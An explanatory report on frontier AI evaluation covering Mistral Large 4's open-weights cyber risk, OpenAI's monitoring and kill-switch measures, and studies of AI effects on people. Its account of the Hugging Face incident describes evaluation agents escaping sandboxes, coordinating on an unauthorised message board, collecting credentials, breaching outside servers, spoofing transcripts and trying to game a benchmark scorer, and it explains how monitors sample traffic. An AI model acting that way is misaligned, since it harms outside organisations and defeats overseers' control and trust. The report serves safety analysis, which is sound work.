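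When the French company Mistral released a stronger open model in 2026, it changed both the access channel and the weights. On 6 October, it offered a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its API and announced that the weights would follow by the end of the month. In the meantime, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities would test the same model with less moderation and more cyber capability. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, named after the model's nickname, reported that Mistral would release the weights once the security tests were complete.

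The model that Mistral released on 29 October had gone through three more weeks of reinforcement learning than the preview. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work, rose from 28% to 41% (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Even thorough tests of the preview therefore can't establish what the downloadable model can do.

Mistral reassessed the model, at least on benchmarks. It reports that the new version scored 51% on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, a set of independent tests of how well a model finds, reproduces and repairs software flaws. The preview had scored 50%. The new version also refused an average of 96.6% of malicious cyber requests from three public test sets, compared with 95% for the preview, 94% for Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

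The refusal rate is good evidence of what a casual user can get from the unaltered model, but it provides very little evidence of what a determined attacker can get. Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак*, reports that the licence allows further training, which can remove refusals. A criminal would do this even if the licence forbade it. It isn't clear whether Mistral or its partners trained the model to stop refusing before they tested it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or whether the partners tested the final weights. Testing with less moderation gives a better estimate of what a downloader can do than testing the ordinary API, but the tested model may still have its trained refusals.

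According to Antipov, Mistral noticed that the model might be able to help with real attacks. The model refused to attack live targets in the requests Mistral had observed, and the company plans to keep improving the safeguards. It can do this for its own API, where it sees the requests, but not for copies that people have already downloaded. iXBT's *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports that Mistral also warns that its API safeguards don't transfer to those copies and that organisations running them need their own.

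Mistral has a separate variant of the model for more advanced security work. Le Café du Geek's *Mistral Large 4 dévoile ses poids* (2026) describes access under contract for selected partners, who may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to attack. This is similar to Anthropic's vetted access to Mythos 5, except that the public can download the model that Mistral's variant was built from. Someone with enough skill could try to train a similar variant without signing a contract. How close they would get is unknown, and it would be useful for Mistral to measure.

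Running the model takes powerful hardware, but not a data centre. Stanciuc reports that a compressed version runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips. People can also use it through several hosting services.

CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reports that Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, accepts that "it's impossible to contain access" after a release. He sees this as a benefit as well as a risk, because nobody can cut off the users. Mistral argues that losing access in the middle of a cyberattack could itself be a serious security problem. Such a loss is more than a theoretical worry, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended in June. A hospital relying on either to defend its network would have lost it with almost no warning, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working. But the government also could not have stopped anyone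 from misusing the downloaded model.

### What a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open models. The table applies them to a criminal who downloads a model like Mistral Large 4 to break into companies.

| Step | Question for this case |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Which criminals would use the model, against which companies, and how? |
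| Measure the existing risk | How often do they succeed with ordinary hacking tools, search engines and closed models? |
| Examine existing defences | How many of their attacks do software updates and network monitoring already stop? |
| Look for evidence of marginal risk | How much more often do they succeed with the open model, given those defences? |
| Ask how easily people can defend against the new risk | Can software maintainers use the same model to find and repair the flaws first? |
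| State the uncertainties and assumptions | Would the answer change if someone trained the model further or gave it better tools? |

Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies of misuse usually left out some of these steps, and concluded that there was too little research to establish the marginal risk well. Their framework doesn't always support open release. They thought the evidence of added risk was much stronger for fake intimate images than for automated searches for software flaws.

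A benchmark score fills in very little of the table. On Mistral's own chart of Cyber Index scores, for example, two other open models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, score higher than Mistral Large 4, at 56% and 57%. This suggests that the release added little to what a criminal could already download. But the scores don't measure how often any of the three would succeed against a defended company, and Mistral Large 4 may be better than the other two at some part of an attack.

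If developers compare each new open model only with earlier ones, the total added risk can far exceed the limit they set for a single release. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success per attempt without AI, and each new open model raises that chance by 0.2 percentage points. With 20 attempts a year, each release adds 0.04 expected successful attacks a year, so a developer with a limit of 0.05 per release would approve it. After ten releases, the attacker's chance is 3% and the total increase is 0.4 expected successful attacks a year, eight times the limit, even though each developer stayed within it.

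This problem arises when developers compare a release only with the latest rival. Kapoor and colleagues partly avoid it because they compare open models with a world that has none. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline for biology also avoids it, because small increases add up when every release is measured against the same baseline.

A fixed baseline also has a drawback. Withholding the tenth model would prevent only 0.04 attacks a year, because the nine earlier ones are already available, but it would deny honest users the whole benefit of the new model. The developer therefore needs the total risk to judge whether open models together have become too dangerous, and the added risk to judge how much its own restraint would achieve. If the total is too high but each model adds little, no single developer can do much about it, which is a reason for a shared limit.

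### How far open models trail

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Scores from autumn 2026 suggest that the gap varies with the kind of task.

In coding, the closed models were clearly ahead. At the end of October, Mistral reported that its 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 was the best score of any open model. Mythos 5.1 had scored 60.9% when Anthropic released it on 1 September, so on this test open models were at least two months behind, and probably more. The companies may have used different scaffolds, but a gap of almost 20 points is large. Human graders also preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code to Mistral Large 4's 78% of the time. But Mistral gained 13 points in three weeks, so the gap could close quickly.

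Cybersecurity is harder to judge. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives the results of the three tests in the Cyber Index, from early October:

| Model | Access | CWE-Bench | DeepsecBench | CyberGym-E2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Open | 63% | 26% | 79% |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | Weights due later that month | 51% | 16% | 82% |
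| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 68% | 27% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 63% | 37% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with fallback | Closed | 58% | 27% | 1% |

The test in the last column requires a model to reproduce a real flaw and then repair it, which defenders often need to do. Astra and Opus 5.5 declined some tasks, and Mistral attributes their near-zero scores to refusals. For the closed models, the column therefore measures what a customer can get from a product with safeguards. It provides almost no evidence of what the weights could do, so it doesn't show that Astra is worse at hacking than Mistral's model. Astra's lead on DeepsecBench, where it scored 37%, is better evidence that the best closed model is still ahead in some kinds of security work.

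The gaps in capability and access both matter for a decision about open weights. The capability gap indicates how long it may take before anyone can download a model as strong as Astra. The access gap indicates what a criminal can get today, and open models may already be ahead there. Suppose an open model gives an attacker half as much help as the best closed model, adding 1 percentage point to the chance of success instead of 2. With 20 attempts a year and no safeguards, it would add 0.2 successful attacks a year, 20 times as many as the stronger model would add in a well-protected chat product.

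The capability gap also limits how long the closed model's safeguards can help. If an equally strong open model arrives after six months, the safeguards will have prevented about 0.2 attacks, and blocked attackers can then download the open model instead. The value of those six months depends largely on how defenders used them. A software company that used Astra to find and fix flaws in its software would be less vulnerable to attackers using the open model, but a hospital that hadn't installed the fixes would be no safer than before.

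## What must be assessed before a model leaves the company?

Customers first use a model as a chat product, an API, an agent or a downloaded file. By then its developer has usually spent months training it, testing it and letting staff use it, often with tools and with fewer safeguards than customers will get. An assessment of the finished product comes too late to prevent harm during those months. If the company never intends to sell the model, that assessment may never happen.

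### Korzekwa's argument

*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes a common kind of policy proposal, in which a company builds an AI, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. This approach suits most products because their defects endanger the public only once they are in use, as with a faulty brake line in a car.

Korzekwa, who wrote for the research group AI Impacts, thinks the approach fails for advanced AI in two ways. Tests of a finished AI don't reliably predict how it will behave in use. In one experiment, a simulated robot that had to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to succeed. AI can also do harm while its developers are still training or testing it. It may seek influence outside its test environment, and it is hard to confine if it can exploit flaws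 in computers or persuade staff to help.

In 2023 there was little evidence of AI causing harm before release. Korzekwa's examples included a game-playing program that exploited a glitch to raise its score, and old malware that spread between computers without any intelligence. He accepts that product-safety rules could be part of a wider approach. He offers some principles for an alternative, including that the risk to the public begins during development, but doesn't propose a full one.

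### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company runs such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, and that it ran these with fewer safeguards than its products have. The agents mainly responsible for the incident ran on IM1, an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not intend to release IM1.

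OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without the internet. The agents got around both restrictions and looked for help with their tasks on other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days that three outside researchers spent at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents did and why. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and that 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

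Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and agents running on Sol copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Other agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own security alert.

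The attack didn't even help the agents cheat. According to Greenblatt's short summary of the investigation (2026), within four hours they had found a cheat that worked across ExploitGym, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. Most already had the right answer, but they had read online that the benchmark also checks how an agent found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

The incident is a much better example of harm before release than any Korzekwa had in 2023, and a rule that applied only at release would never have covered IM1. The incident is weaker evidence for his worry about AI that seeks influence, because the agents were mostly trying to get a better score. But some did start collecting access and credentials, unrelated to their own tasks, for the group to use.

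eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which their models had reached real organisations during evaluations. Anthropic's disclosure, on 30 July, concerned three organisations that its models had breached during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

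### The test environment as a deployment

OpenAI had relied on several parts of the test environment that turned out to be weak.

| Part | What OpenAI relied on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, an isolated virtual computer for each agent | Its own earlier tests, which had validated the sandbox | Agents reached the internet |
| Shared service for installing software | Agents would use it only to install software | Agents used it as a message board |
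| Separation between agents | Each agent would work alone | Agents shared findings and divided up the work |
| Monitoring of agents' reasoning | Coverage of many training runs and most internal coding agents, which it considered the riskiest uses | No such monitor ran on these tests |

All of these are outside the weights, so a test of the model alone could not have revealed them. The test environment was itself a deployment, with its own users, tools, permissions and network, and it needed to be assessed before the capability test began.

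The model was also riskier in the laboratory than in the product. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. ChatGPT's standing instructions and harness could reduce that tendency more than 100-fold. Tests of the finished product could therefore have made a model look far safer than it was in the laboratory.

The number of agents matters too. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking out by itself. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one breaks out is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. If each agent's chance were 100 times smaller, that probability would fall to about 1.2%. One escape may be enough, because the agent can tell the others how it got out.

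To find out what a model can do, testers remove refusals, supply tools and allow large token budgets. The model is also most likely to break out under these conditions, but testers can't just switch on all the product's safeguards, because blocking an agent or telling it to be cautious may lower its score. OpenAI found that the July incident came mainly from agents using extremely high reasoning effort, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Test designers can reduce the pressure from such tasks by giving agents an acceptable way to stop.

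Cutting off an agent's internet access during a capability test protects outsiders, but the results can then understate what a customer's agent could do with a search engine. Monitoring is easier to combine with such a test because it doesn't have to change what the agent does until someone intervenes.

In September, OpenAI called for companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should use versions of the model saved partway through training to attack every service it could touch during training. Those attacks need their own safety analysis. The guidelines also recommend storing transcripts where nobody can alter them. This would make investigations more reliable, since 7% of the transcripts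 METR examined were spoofed, according to noze. However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

### Why the Critical level applies during development

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

OpenAI associates High models with existing routes to severe harm. Many of these routes depend on an outsider using the model, so keeping it private removes much of the risk. A Critical model might attack well-defended systems without human help, so it can be dangerous wherever it runs with tools, including in a laboratory.

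But this rule would not have covered IM1. Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in September and then released, was its first model at that level, so IM1 had caused harm during development without a Critical rating. The rule may also apply too late, because a company has to test a model to find out whether it is Critical, and those tests may be the most dangerous thing the model has done so far.

A company can avoid some of this by treating a model as Critical until tests rule it out. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, applying its strictest security while the rating was still uncertain. OpenAI's monitoring rule also applies below the Critical level.

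### Three stages and four layers

In November 2026, OpenAI described four layers of protection: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block particular actions, and monitoring. It relies on them differently in each of the three stages of a model's lifecycle.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxes; no live internet during frontier training | Sandboxing and monitoring |
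| Internal deployment | The wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to, such as their own computers | Alignment and system-level controls |

At the internal access stage, OpenAI is particularly concerned about models evading security limits or sending confidential information to the wrong place, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the announcement.

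The shift is hard to avoid, because a model that can't reach a company's code can't do much useful work on it. But as the isolation weakens, the company depends more on the model's own behaviour, and most of its evidence about that behaviour comes from the sandbox. That evidence may be misleading if the model acts differently when it recognises a test. Internal use gives the company a chance to discover this while only its own staff are using the model, but the events of July showed that a model can harm outsiders before it reaches even that stage.

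OpenAI also continuously tests whether teams of its strongest models can reach the internet, escape their sandboxes or contact agents they should be isolated from. This gives better evidence that the sandbox is secure than validating it once, because the attacks get stronger as the models improve.

### Detecting a breakout and stopping it

Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* describes how OpenAI's monitors work. Detectors that use little compute first scan the model's internal activity. A second model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent can examine its whole history. For sensitive work, a final check compares the transcript with network logs, which should help if the transcript is false.

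OpenAI isn't yet sure that the lightweight detectors recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also passes on a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag. If the detectors miss 10 instances of the same kind of action, the sample has a 40% chance of including at least one. With 60 missed instances, the chance is 95%. The sample could therefore catch a campaign that lasts for days but would probably miss a single act.

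OpenAI tested this system by replaying the recorded activity from July. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that no one has published an independent check of this result. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so the replay is a fairly easy test.

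On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access from an environment that should have had none. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which left staff unsure whether it should have stopped. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

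OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a new central system that cuts off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. If detection were as fast as it was in September, shutdown would come at most about 46 minutes after breakout. That would have been fast enough in July, but an agent that could do its damage in ten minutes might finish before the alert. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent results for the system.

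### The cost, and whether it is enough

OpenAI says that monitoring needs about a fifth more computing overall, though the amount varies substantially between kinds of work. Halts also delayed training. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the September halt ended on 1 October. Including the two-week pause announced in August, OpenAI had stopped some of its most advanced training for about 25 of the 73 days since it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack.

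Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI agrees that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. But better monitors would not fix every failure that led to the July incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant this was. They had the shared service rebuilt and restarted the tests, and the agents soon made another board. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run.

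One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. If so, companies can't count on learning from failures that do so little damage. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them.

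According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control". In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. Their first assessments focus on training and internal use. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether tests can provoke this, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

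In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says their access falls short of the employee-level access promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any removals affect its conclusions.

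## What do tests of the AI alone miss about people and society?

Full access to OpenAI's models lets outside assessors study how the models behave, but it doesn't show them how a patient would describe an illness to a model or whether a voter would believe its arguments. Safety depends on context, so researchers also have to study the people who use an AI and the society around them.

### Three layers of evaluation

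*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety evaluation into three layers. The capability layer covers the AI and its technical parts, including training data and filters. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the AI, and the systemic impact layer covers its effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

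The main example is misinformation. Suppose a chatbot answers a million people's questions about a vaccine each year, and 4% of its answers contain a false claim (the numbers are invented). A capability test can measure the 4%, but not how many of the 40,000 people who receive a false claim will believe it. If an experiment finds that a quarter of volunteers believe the false claims they receive, the chatbot misleads about 10,000 people a year. Adding links to official sources might cut that share from a quarter to a tenth, or 4,000 people, even though the model makes as many errors as before.

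The effect on public health also depends on things outside the chatbot, which an experiment with separate volunteers would not reveal. If the 10,000 people live all over a large country, the vaccination rate will hardly change, but if many of them live in the same few towns, the disease could spread there. Doctors and journalists may correct the false claims, or people who hear about the errors may stop trusting accurate sources too.

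| Layer | What researchers measure in the vaccine example | Typical methods | Share of evaluations found in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | How often answers are false | Benchmarks, human ratings of outputs, adversarial testing | 85.6% |
| Human interaction | How many users believe the false claims | Experiments, user research, monitoring of use | 9.1% |
| Systemic impact | Changes in vaccination, disease and public trust | Pilot releases, impact assessments, forecasts | 5.3% |

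*Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reports the shares, which come from a survey of the evaluations that Weidinger and her co-authors knew of in October 2023. It also suggests a division of labour. AI developers are well placed to test capability, while public authorities and the companies that build applications can study how users fare. Governments and other public bodies are best placed to study effects on society.

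In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) extended the search to December 2023, covering more than 200 evaluations. They again found that most assessed only the model's output. One likely reason is that AI researchers know automated benchmarks well and prefer them. Another is that outsiders can easily test a company's model through its API but usually can't inspect its training data or filters. Both surveys counted published methods, not how often companies used each one, and both predate the three experiments described below.

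*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives slightly different figures for the end of 2023. Under 6% of evaluations covered human interaction, and under 10% covered wider context. The exact split is uncertain, so the figures are approximate, but capability tests are the great majority in every count.

Their essay calls for evaluation to become a science, with measurements that give consistent results and predict what happens in real use. Researchers would keep using later evidence to correct early tests. For example, monitoring might show that an AI's computer code works but that users often misunderstand and misapply it. Testers could then start checking before release both whether the code runs and whether people can understand it. The essay also argues that this work needs lasting institutions and much more money.

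### Novices in a biology laboratory

Leading models outscore experts on some written tests of biological knowledge, including how to plan and troubleshoot experiments. But someone who wants to make a virus also has to handle cells and chemicals. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much the models help beginners with this practical work.

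The trial ran from June to August 2025 and had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Everyone worked alone, with no instructions beyond the goals, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The core sequence of tasks was to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus.

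Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues estimated that people with AI succeeded 0.79 times as often as those without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI was 6.6%, the rate with AI could plausibly have been between about 2% and 17%.

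That range is too wide to settle a decision about safeguards. In the earlier residual-risk example, the hypothetical chat product added 2 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success (d). The trial's results are compatible with a d of zero or of almost 11 points. The higher value would raise the expected number of extra attacks from that product from 0.01 to about 0.05 a year. The comparison is also loose because the trial did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory.

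The trial was imprecise because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage with AI than without it. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that combined all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes 1, which would mean no benefit.

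The participants' records help explain why models with strong test scores led to so little practical success. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner may not notice these errors. Four in ten participants with AI access never uploaded a photograph to the models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

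Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a good estimate of the worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and someone with more practice might get more from the same models. The models are also more than a year old, and GPT-5 became available only in the last few weeks of the trial, so the result is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

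### Members of the public with a medical problem

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment to measure at what point the help an AI could give is lost. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to imagine having each problem at home. The participants had to name conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

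When the researchers gave the models the full description directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

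Part of the loss occurred before the models gave any advice. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations, depending on the model.

The rest of the loss occurred when users chose among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. The users' final lists were hardly better, at 39%. Repeated attempts have the same weakness, since extra answers don't help someone who can't recognise the right one. The advice was also inconsistent. Two people described symptoms of a type of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and one got correct advice to seek emergency care while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

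Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about conditions for which people using the models scored below 20% in the experiment. The researchers also repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results were only weakly related to the human results.

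The three models are now old, and a newer one might ask better questions or give clearer advice. The participants were also pretending to be ill, so they may have taken less care than people who really were. But a company can't assume that a model with a higher exam score has solved the problem, because these three models already scored well on exams when the people using them were failing.

In both experiments, a person had to use the AI's help to get the result. An agent that breaks into a network by itself doesn't have to explain each step to a beginner, so these losses are a poor guide to how much an agent's test score overstates the danger.

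### Conversations that change people's minds

Persuasion is an effect on people, so only an experiment with people can measure it directly. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They released the work in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, and then rated the statement again. The conversation typically lasted about 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether the persuader was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened without persuasion.

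The human debaters competed for prizes of up to £1,000, which gave them a strong reason to try hard. They included four world champions, and they chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
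| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The researchers then coached the debaters with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 points. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters. A company could therefore make a product less persuasive by limiting the length and speed of its messages, without changing the model.

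The limits reduced the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. A test of factual accuracy alone would therefore be a poor measure of how persuasive a model is.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

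Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

These numbers don't measure how much AI would change an election. The participants were paid to talk to a stranger, and most voters might ignore the message. If 5% of voters had such a conversation and kept a 1.9-point change, the average change across all voters would be about 0.1 points. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but rival campaigns using the same AI might partly cancel each other out.

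### How to study effects on society

Researchers can study such effects with usage data, incident reports, staged releases and population studies. These methods differ in how well they can show that the AI caused a change.

A developer's usage data can show how many people asked a chatbot about an election and what it replied, but it can't normally show what they would have believed without the chatbot. Even if many of them later changed their vote, they may have asked because they already had doubts, so the data is weak evidence that the chatbot changed their minds. Usage data can still improve earlier tests. The 2025 essay on evaluation science calls tools such as Anthropic's Clio promising. Clio finds patterns in real conversations that testers could turn into benchmarks.

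Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a US database of suspected vaccine side effects, which helped researchers discover that COVID-19 vaccines could cause inflammation of the heart. Health authorities then issued a warning and changed the dosage advice for boys aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

A count of reports is difficult to interpret without knowing how many people were exposed and how often the problem occurs anyway. Suppose a million people use a companion chatbot, and 40 of them report a psychotic episode in one month. If 50 in a million people normally have an episode each month, the 40 reports are no sign of an increase. But if only a tenth of episodes are reported, the true number is 400, eight times the normal rate. A single report can be enough to establish the cause when a log records every step,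 as with the agent that cancelled another customer's gym booking.

A staged release gives some people or places access before others, so the two groups can be compared. Suppose a company launches a voice generator in one of two similar regions, and monthly scam reports rise from 100 to 130 there and from 100 to 120 in the other region. Judging by the second region, 20 of the 30 extra reports in the first would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the launch is 10 extra reports a month, not 30.

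This estimate assumes that scams would otherwise have risen equally in both regions. That is more plausible if the company uses many regions and randomly chooses which get access first. If it starts with volunteers or trusted customers, they may differ from everyone else. Scammers in the first region may also call people in the second, which would make the effect look too small.

A population study compares whole groups, such as towns where many people use chatbots and towns where few do, on outcomes like vaccination rates. It can capture effects that spread from users to other people, which an experiment on individuals usually misses. But the towns may also differ in age, income or access to doctors, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

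A sudden interruption can provide better evidence. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, every customer lost access at once, for a reason unrelated to their work. Researchers could compare firms that had relied on it heavily with similar firms that hadn't, before and during the suspension. Since firms could switch to another company's model, the comparison would measure the effect of losing Fable 5, not of AI as a whole.

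Before release, evaluators can use forecasts and simulations to explore how false claims or a disease might spread, but the results depend on assumptions about how people will behave, which may be untested.

### Evidence that arrives after release

One objection is that the best evidence about society arrives too late to prevent a catastrophe. A company can't wait for a pandemic to find out whether its model helps people start one, and it can't withdraw open weights if they turn out to be harmful.

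Staged release doesn't remove this problem, because the most dangerous users are rare. If 100 million people use a product and 20 of them seriously try to make a biological weapon each year, a release to a random 1% would include an average of 0.2 such people a year, so a year without an attack would provide almost no evidence about the risk of a full release.

The objection is much weaker for the human interaction layer. All three experiments were controlled, and a company could run similar ones before selling a model. The main obstacles are time and cost. The biology trial took roughly 22,600 hours of participants' time, and its results appeared about six months after it ended. A company could run shorter trials on individual tasks, such as growing cells, where enough people succeed to detect a difference. These trials would provide less evidence about whether anyone could complete the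 whole sequence.

Tests of the model alone can overstate or understate its effects on people. A model's score of 94.9% greatly overstated how well people would identify an illness with its help. A test of factual accuracy could understate a model's influence, since inaccurate claims can also persuade people. A company that relied only on such tests might restrict a model that gives attackers little practical help and release one that is unusually good at manipulating people.

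Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing before release, when problems are easier to fix, and monitoring afterwards for harms that nobody foresaw. The weight each kind of evidence deserves depends on which mistake would be worse. If a model might help cause a pandemic, overestimating the danger delays a useful product, while underestimating it could lead to many deaths. A high capability score is then a good reason to require safeguards, and a trial as imprecise as the one in 2025 doesn't justify removing them. For a medical chatbot, an exam score is evidence of medical knowledge, but the company still needs a trial with ordinary people to find out whether they get better advice.

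## Do aviation, car and medical-device rules certify parts or wholes?

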